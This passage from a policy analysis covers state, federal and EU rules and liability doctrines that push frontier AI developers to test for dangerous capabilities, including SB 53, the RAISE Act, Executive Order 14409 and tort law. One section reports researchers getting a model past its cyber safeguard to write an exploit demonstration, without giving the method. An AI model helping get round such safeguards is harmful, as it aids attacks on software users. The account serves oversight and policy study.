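Suppose a company's framework promises expert red-teaming for any new model that outperforms human experts on a virology benchmark, but the company releases such a model without it. California's attorney general would have to prove what the framework promised, that the model met the condition, and that the company did not do the red-teaming. The attorney general would not have to show that the model was dangerous, or argue over which methods are state of the art, as the Commission might have to under Article 55. A company that had never promised the red-teaming could release an identical model without breaking this rule.

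The main argument for this approach is that good testing practice changes faster than statutes do. Within about a year, for example, the best AI models went from solving none of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges to being able to solve most of them. A fixed exam written into SB 53 could have been out of date within months of the law taking effect. A company can update its framework as soon as it learns of a better test.

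The Legislature also built on an existing practice. It found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 extends the practice to large developers that would rather not take part and makes it harder for the others to abandon a promise quietly. The state also needs few technical experts to administer the law, which helps because it would struggle to outbid the companies for them.

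A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, because every precise commitment gives the attorney general something to sue over. A developer that commits to a particular study and score takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" evaluations, even if the first developer is much safer. This gives lawyers reviewing a draft framework a reason to replace specific numbers with vague wording.

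SB 53 also allows a developer to keep its ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy and put only those it is most confident of meeting in the document it can be fined for breaking. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework. That may be a sensible way to organise different duties, and it does not show that the compliance framework is weaker.

Publication limits this to some extent, because journalists, customers and rivals can compare frameworks, and a company that weakens its own has to explain why. A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A company could therefore break the law by claiming to test rigorously when its framework commits it to very little. However, SB 53 sets no standard for the explanation, and a company can use a weaker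 framework for up to 30 days before publishing the change. The law is better suited to enforcing the commitments of a careful company than to getting a careless company to strengthen its framework.

California's Legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have challenged a dangerous release even if the developer had fully followed its own safety protocol. SB 53 has no such prohibition on release. Its findings mention that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but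 its penalty clause does not punish carelessness in itself.

The choice to require companies to follow their own frameworks was partly political. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills through June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones won little support, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies accept this duty more easily because they have usually written most of the framework already.

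### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to SB 53, and that legislators then won back some stronger terms. She signed the final version in March 2026.

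Amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendments also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue test.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's and New York's laws. A company can therefore probably use much the same framework in all three states.

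| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Standard deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
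| Main addition to California's approach | | A new office with power to write rules | Annual independent audits from January 1, 2028 |

The shorter deadlines will matter most in a fast-moving case, such as the theft of a model. In Illinois, the developer sends the report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). A national developer will probably follow the 72-hour limit everywhere, since it would make little sense to report an incident to Illinois and then wait another twelve days to tell California.

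New York's rulemaking power could matter more than its deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, says the power belongs to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can make rules under SB 53 only to let companies report incidents under an equivalent federal standard. If New York's office can go further and specify what an adequate framework contains, it could, without new legislation, answer the objection that companies will promise too little.

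Illinois addresses a different weakness of SB 53, under which nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it keeps its promises. Illinois requires developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent in California or New York. The act also regulates the auditor's access and the publication of results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

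An auditor with good access could discover that a promised study never took place, or that the company ignored a result that should have triggered new safeguards, which would make breaches of a framework much harder to hide. But the audit measures a company against its own commitments, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. The audit is also annual, though a company may release several models in a year, whereas the European code requires outside testing before most releases. And because the developer hires the auditor, an auditor who wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient.

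### Enforcement so far

No penalty case under SB 53 itself had become public by early December 2026. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, the complaint's caption cited unfair competition and public nuisance law instead of SB 53 (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

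Eleven months is a short time to judge a law of this kind. The absence of penalties could mean that developers are complying well, or that violations are hard for outsiders to detect.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

SB 53 yields to any federal law that preempts, or displaces, state rules on the same subject. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed one. The Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were trying again by November 2025.

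President Trump then turned to executive power, in steps described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order of December 11, 2025 told the US attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement in which it argued that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

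None of these steps repeals a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to do so, and the task force would have to convince a court. Pressure may still work without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May with a version that EPIC considers weaker on safety and testing, before any court had decided the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had brought against the original. The suits may not have been the reason for the change, but other states will have noticed that it followed them.

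In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). LawAI, a legal research organisation, opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

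The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill's preemption clause targets. Under the bill, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. They would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for companies that use AI, and control over their own purchasing. The word "new" could support an argument that laws already in force would survive, even though the summary describes such laws as targets.

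In exchange, developers would face federal duties that are tougher in several respects:

- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer decide entirely for itself how little to promise.
- Large developers would need an annual independent audit, and the largest would also need a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
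- Penalties for breaking the disclosure, audit and verification duties would reach $1 million per violation per day.
- The Secretary of Commerce could temporarily suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that violated such an order would risk up to $10 million per violation per day.

The bill would also fill some gaps in SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with developing a cyber weapon, even when a human is in charge. Loss of control would count as an incident even if no one was injured. A company with only $50 million in revenue would qualify as a large developer if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, so the bill would cover a rich laboratory with few customers. Replacing the state laws with this bill would therefore strengthen the duty to test if the federal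 government used its powers. The risk for the states is that they would give up their own powers and then depend on an administration that prefers light regulation.

Trahan has since moved further toward the states. According to Broadband Breakfast, her November version calls for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand and federal law would override weaker ones. Somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective, which could be hard when a state has a shorter reporting deadline but a lower fine. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and it will need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

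## Federal testing arrangements and government purchasing rules

Congress has not required any developer to test for dangerous capabilities, but federal agencies can influence testing. They buy a lot of AI and can attach conditions to each purchase. They also test new models themselves under voluntary agreements with developers. So far, the purchase conditions mostly protect the government's own data, while the agreements address national security threats.

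### From a clause in a tender to a test

Suppose a federal agency wants an AI system to answer questions from the public, and its tender requires every bidder to submit an uplift study of the underlying model. A bidder without a study must commission one or lose the contract. A bidder that rents its model from a developer has to get the study from that developer. An official reads the results and decides whether to buy.

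A purchasing rule can work faster than a fine because the agency reviews every bid and does not have to prove a violation. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can also owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

Passing the demand down to AI providers is harder in practice. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause*, a law firm's commentary on a draft federal clause from March 2026, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The draft would have made the company certify that its AI provider met every requirement, but its agreement with the provider is a standard online one that it cannot negotiate. The company could either give up the sale or sign the certification and hope that the provider complied.

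A developer that never sells to the government can ignore a purchase condition, and one that builds a separate government version might test only that version. The incentive to comply also depends on the contract's size. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is far more than California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but a company that is refused a contract loses only the profit it would have made.

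The buyer's own interests are a bigger obstacle. An agency that buys a document tool wants it to be accurate and to keep files private. If another customer uses the same model to design a virus, the agency's documents are unaffected. Officials would therefore pay for dangerous-capability testing only if they chose to use their budget to protect the public as well as to get a good product.

### What federal buyers ask for

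The main rules come from the White House budget office, which sends agencies memoranda on using and buying AI, and from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies share. The defence department also has its own rules.

| Rule | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Budget office memo M-25-21 (April 2025) | Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it and assess its effects |
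| Budget office memo M-25-22 (April 2025) | Contracts must protect privacy and government data and avoid dependence on one supplier; agencies should favour American AI |
| Budget office memo M-26-04 (December 2025) | Language models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and suppliers must provide documents such as model cards |
| GSA's AI clause (October 2026) | Suppliers must give notice of model changes and access to the new model, which the agency can test |
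| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon must develop security standards for AI suppliers, covering theft, tampering and insiders |

None of these provisions requires CBRN or hacking test results as a condition of sale. The tests in M-25-21 check whether a system works for the agency's purpose. The defence standards concern how well a supplier protects its systems, which is little evidence of how well its model could attack other systems. M-26-04 might incidentally produce relevant evidence, because a document like the Mythos Preview system card contains CBRN and cyber results, but a card without them could also satisfy the memo.

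GSA spent much of 2026 working on its clause. The June draft applied to contracts in which a large language model processes government data. PubKGroup, a publication on federal contracting, lists the draft's main requirements, including government ownership of the data, a ban on using it to train models, notice of incidents within 72 hours, and steps to limit foreign control. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the requirements would have bound the whole supply chain, including developers with no direct contract with the government.

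In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to other parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA then issued the clause as a "deviation", a departure from its normal purchasing regulations that it can use before it completes formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19 and includes changes some industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

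For testing, the most useful part of the clause is the buyer's right to try a new model. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies copy all three elements: advance notice, access to the successor model, and tests run by the buyer. A government buyer with the right experts could use that access to look for hacking skills, but most agencies will probably check whether their documents still come out correctly.

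Public bodies in Europe can choose whether to use the European Commission's model contract clauses for AI, updated in March 2025. The clauses require the supplier of a high-risk system to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to test the system for its intended purpose. Like the American rules, they concern the product as the buyer uses it, so they would not normally lead anyone to run an uplift study.

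### The proposal to bar Chinese models

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese AI models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but the recommendation is not law. In their report, the chairs warned that American companies were widely adopting these models and that removing them later would take years (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

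GSA had already tried a version of this idea in its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which defined American AI as systems developed and produced in the United States. The draft also banned foreign AI outright, but GSA softened the ban in June.

A ban of this kind would give contractors a strong reason to find out where a model comes from, but not what it can do. Testing would not affect eligibility, because the ban would exclude Chinese developers even if they tested well and allow American developers even if they tested nothing. The ban might increase testing slightly if contractors switched to American developers that have duties under state law. Origin may be a reasonable criterion for addressing the chairs' concerns about security and dependence on China, but it is a poor substitute for a capability test.

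### When the buyer objects to a restriction

A large buyer can also press a developer to remove limits on its model. Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let the military use its model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, one against mass surveillance of Americans and one against fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that the law should determine how the military uses a tool, and that a supplier should have no veto.

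Anthropic did not give in, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Defense Department also moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can make a company lose business with other defence contractors too. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank aligned with the Democrats. The administration was still fighting for the designation in federal court that summer.

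The dispute was about what the military could do with the model, and neither it nor the usage limits had much to do with tests for biological weapons. But GSA's March draft would have brought the same approach to civilian purchasing, where it could have affected misuse safeguards directly. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. A filter on virology questions arguably enforces such a policy, so a developer might have had to build a version without it.

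GSA removed both provisions in June, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains. The revised licence covers only the purposes in the contract and the features that the supplier sells commercially, which largely solves the problem for civilian contracts under the GSA clause. The revision does not change what happened to Anthropic, which lost its federal customers for keeping a restriction. No rule requires an uplift study, so no company has lost federal customers for skipping one.

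### Federal testing by agreement

The government examines dangerous capabilities more directly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and it later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

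The agreements let CAISI test a model before release and keep studying it afterwards. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, for the same reason that Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which is useful for weapons research because a good test may contain information that a private company should not hold.

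CAISI's remit covers national security risks generally, so it can include biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking. The agreements therefore provide an outside check by people with relevant expertise, which most purchasing rules lack. However, they do not provide a penalty. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", and a company that dislikes the results can still release its model without CAISI's permission.

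### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April led the White House to go further. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the defence of government networks and other computer systems. Section 3, on new models, gave agencies 60 days to do two things.

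The first was to develop a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects classified networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Keeping the benchmarks secret prevents developers from training models on the questions, but it also means outside researchers cannot check whether the questions are any good.

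The second was to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model in development counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", and help choose which partners get it early. Those partners are meant to use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

The American period of thirty days is close to the 20 business days that the European code gives as an example of enough time for testing. It is a maximum, and it comes before release to selected partners, so the public may wait longer. The order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, one of the code's four named risks. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

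The order sets no penalty for developers that don't participate. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose review took more than 30 days could not sue under the order.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration then declined to publish the framework. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

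Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended White House briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, a model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. These restrictions would burden a company that relies on its newest model for its own research.

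Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The government learns more about what users will get by testing a nearly finished model. But these tests come too late to influence most of the training, and they do little about the risks of a model that staff have already been using for months.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for open models. A company can add a filter to a closed model or shut it off, as Anthropic has done, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The administration may have wanted to avoid burdening open developers, and the text reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

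The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. If the benchmarks are badly designed, nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to notice. The order requires the director to consult other officials, and Axios reported that several of them take part in reviews. But consultation inside the government is a weaker check than having someone independent repeat the test.

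The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services. These centres already have secure facilities and depend on the Defense Department for money, not on AI companies. Because the NSA is part of that department, the centres would probably be better at resisting pressure from a developer than from the agency whose work they were checking. The federation also wants public criteria for trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and officials can now grant it without explaining their choices.

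### Whether a developer can refuse

Section 3 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, so on paper a developer can refuse either. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked it.

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power, applying export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The controls barred access by foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

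The controls were imposed after a safeguard partly failed. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

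OpenAI had a milder experience. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wide release.

Critics on the right and left concluded that the order was effectively mandatory. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technology companies, described it as a licensing regime that companies could not avoid in practice. It added that nobody knew the requirements, apparently not even the officials in charge. The Center for American Progress called the framework "voluntary" in name only, and pointed out that officials could use secret approvals to favour friendly companies or punish critics.

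The evidence strongly supports part of this. The government can delay a release when it wants to, and a developer that has seen a rival lose its best product for 19 days will take a polite request seriously. Losing 19 days of sales means losing about 5% of a year's sales of the affected models. For a company that earned most of its revenue from those models, the loss would exceed the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, unless customers switched to its older models during those days. The government did not have to win a court case before causing this loss.

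The evidence that companies must hand over models before release is weaker. Anthropic had worked with federal testers for nearly two years and had helped the administration develop the order, so the controls cannot have been a punishment for refusing to take part. OpenAI had also shown the government its model in advance. The evidence would be stronger if a developer had refused early access and then suffered for it, but neither company refused. Both may also have had good reasons to cooperate, since government testers can find problems that the developer missed.

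Anthropic's need for permission to sell to customers outside the federal government explains the pressure better than dependence on federal contracts does. The order to stop using its products had already ended most of its federal sales by June, yet it still made new promises to the government when the controls ended, offering earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

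This gives developers of closed models a strong reason to attack their own cyber safeguards before release, but little idea of how well those safeguards must hold. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a way around a safeguard by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon discovery would probably have scored low for added ability, because weaker models could do the same work. Without an agreed scale, a company that reports a minor flaw in a competitor's model, or in its own, cannot predict whether the government will ask for a fix or take the model away from its users.

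## How liability for harm creates a reason to test

People injured by a model can sue its developer even if the company has satisfied every regulator. Most such suits fall under tort law, which makes people and companies compensate those they wrongfully harm. Victims can bring a tort claim over a danger that no legislature listed, so liability gives developers a reason to look for risks that SB 53 or the European code of practice does not cover. The strength of that reason depends on whether victims could win and collect damages.

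### Three grounds for a lawsuit

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Releasing a model after too few tests could be a breach.

Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. In most American states, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, under a rule called strict liability. The defect can be a manufacturing fault, a bad design or a missing warning. For designs, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have avoided the injury, so what the company could have found out by testing is still relevant.

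Developers can object that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech, not a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida largely refused to dismiss the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The claims included strict liability and negligence, according to the National Law Review. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the company was at fault.

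A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road or river. Public officials usually bring these cases, and they ask mainly for abatement, an order to end the problem or pay for ending it. They can act against a continuing danger without waiting for a disaster. Courts disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. Paint companies paid $305 million in 2019 to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint in old homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

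Lawyers often combine all three. Florida's attorney general did so in a June 2026 suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT users. The suit also accuses both defendants of misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

### When reasonable care includes a test

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a company was careless to leave its barge unattended in New York Harbor, where it broke loose and sank. He reasoned that a company has a duty to take a precaution when the burden of taking it, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Since a safety test rarely removes a danger completely, *P* is best read here as how much testing, and acting on the result, would lower the probability of harm.

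Suppose a test costs $5 million, including the delay to the release, and the harm in question would cost $2 billion. Skipping the test is negligent if the test would cut the probability of that harm by more than a quarter of a percentage point, the reduction at which *P* × *L* equals the cost of the test. A reduction of half a point would make *P* × *L* $10 million, while a tenth of a point would make it only $2 million, too little for skipping the test to be negligent.

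Hand's *L* includes everyone's losses, not just the share the developer would bear. If courts could always identify negligence and award full damages, a developer that skipped a test that reasonable care required would bear all the resulting losses, and skipping the test would no longer save it money.

Courts cannot apply the rule that precisely, because nobody has good data on the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and American judges usually ask juries what a "reasonable person" would have done rather than giving them a formula. Still, the rule is easy to apply to cheap tests. A $50,000 benchmark is worth running against a $2 billion harm if it lowers the probability by more than one in 40,000. A laboratory study costing millions is a harder case, as is a safeguard that would turn away many paying customers.

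### How published promises become the standard of care

Courts also judge care by what others in the same business do. A company that skips a test its competitors all run will struggle to argue that the test is unreasonable. But a developer cannot excuse a missing test by showing that its rivals skip it too. In a 1932 case about two tugboats, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, Hand's court found the owner at fault because they lacked working radios, which would have warned of a storm, even though most tugs had none.

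Safety frameworks and the European code give a claimant's lawyer a detailed account of good practice. If a company promised the European Commission that it would test a model with its safeguards removed, but tested only the finished product, an injured person's lawyer in Ohio could ask why. The code does not bind an American court, and the company could reply that the code goes beyond reasonable care, but it would still have to explain to a jury why its testing fell short of its promise.

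A company's own safety rules can also be used against it in court. California's Supreme Court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) that an employer's safety rules can be evidence of how much care was required. Such rules are not conclusive, because a company's rules may require more than the law does.

In California and many other states, breaking a safety law can also create a presumption of negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but a victim suing for negligence might try to use a breach of it to establish this presumption. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026).

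### When test results become evidence against the company

Ford learned from crash tests that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision, but sold the car without fixing the tank. When a burned passenger sued, evidence of the tests mattered because it showed that Ford had known about the danger. In 1978 the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond what it owes the victim. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that amount in 1981.

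An AI developer's records could do the same. If an expert judged that a model would seriously help weapon-makers and the company released it without new safeguards, that assessment would be among the first documents a claimant's lawyer asked for. American courts generally don't accept a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, but that rule doesn't cover tests done before the accident.

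Some companies may conclude that it is legally safer not to test. Case law partly reduces this incentive. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeal court held that a manufacturer must test its products and know what an expert in its field would know. Under that rule, a developer could not rely on its own ignorance if a standard test would have revealed the danger. But claimants can more easily prove what a company wrote down than what it would have found, so companies still have an incentive to avoid creating damaging records. Reporting laws can strengthen that incentive. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a company has reason to skip a risk assessment, or do it loosely, if the assessment triggers a duty to report and the law sets no minimum for its quality.

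### Where the threat of damages runs out

Causation would be especially hard to prove after a biological attack. The developer could argue that the attacker would have managed with textbooks and a search engine, and that the attacker's crime was the real cause. The developer's own uplift study might be the best evidence against the first argument. Cyberattacks by a model acting alone are easier to trace, because the developer may have logs of everything the model did.

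A company also cannot pay more than it has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion in harm, it would bear 5% of the loss, and it would pay no more if the harm doubled. Insurance can raise this limit only so far. Anthropic warned in a November 2026 filing for its share sale that a catastrophe might exceed what the entire insurance industry could underwrite, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*.

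Developers would face no liability for the worst outcomes, because nobody could sue after human extinction or a collapse that destroyed the courts. Tort law therefore gives developers the weakest financial reason to prevent the largest harms.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a small, compensable injury that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages based on the larger risk the developer took. Developers would therefore pay for the risk of catastrophe after a near miss, while courts could still enforce the judgment. Weil would also apply strict liability to some AI harms and require developers to carry insurance.

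Suppose a release has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, but the developer would ordinarily pay almost none of it. If one such release in ten produces a near miss, a court would have to award $10 billion for each near miss to make developers face the full expected loss. A developer could then save a lot of money by finding and fixing the underlying problem before release, and no official would need to tell it which tests to run.

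American law does not currently work this way. Punitive damages normally require malice, recklessness or something similar, and Weil would drop that requirement. The Constitution also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's actual damages would be acceptable. If the near miss in the example did $10 million in damage, the punitive award would be a thousand times that. The court has let juries consider harm that nearly happened, which helps Weil's case, but probably not enough to justify a multiple of that size.

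The award is also hard to estimate because it depends almost entirely on the chance of an unprecedented disaster, and two honest experts might differ about that chance by a factor of a thousand. A company facing a $10 billion award would have a strong reason to hide its near misses. And some catastrophes may come without a near miss. Careless computer intrusions may well precede a much worse one, but a terrorist group that makes a pathogen with a model's help might succeed the first time.

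These objections weaken the exact calculation more than the basic idea. A court that multiplied damages by five for an alarming near miss would stay within the constitutional guideline and give developers more reason to test than they have now, although the damages would not cover most of the catastrophic risk.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union took a more conventional approach in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into their national laws. It treats software, including AI, as a product and the software's developer as a manufacturer. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the developer was careless.

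Several provisions reward testing. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Lawyers may dispute whether the testing duty in Article 55 of the AI Act is such a rule. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causal link, a victim can also gain a presumption of it by showing that it is likely.

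Under the directive, a developer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The developer's own knowledge doesn't matter, so it can't use this defence if it skipped a well-known test that would have revealed the defect. A developer also can't reduce what it owes the victim just because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

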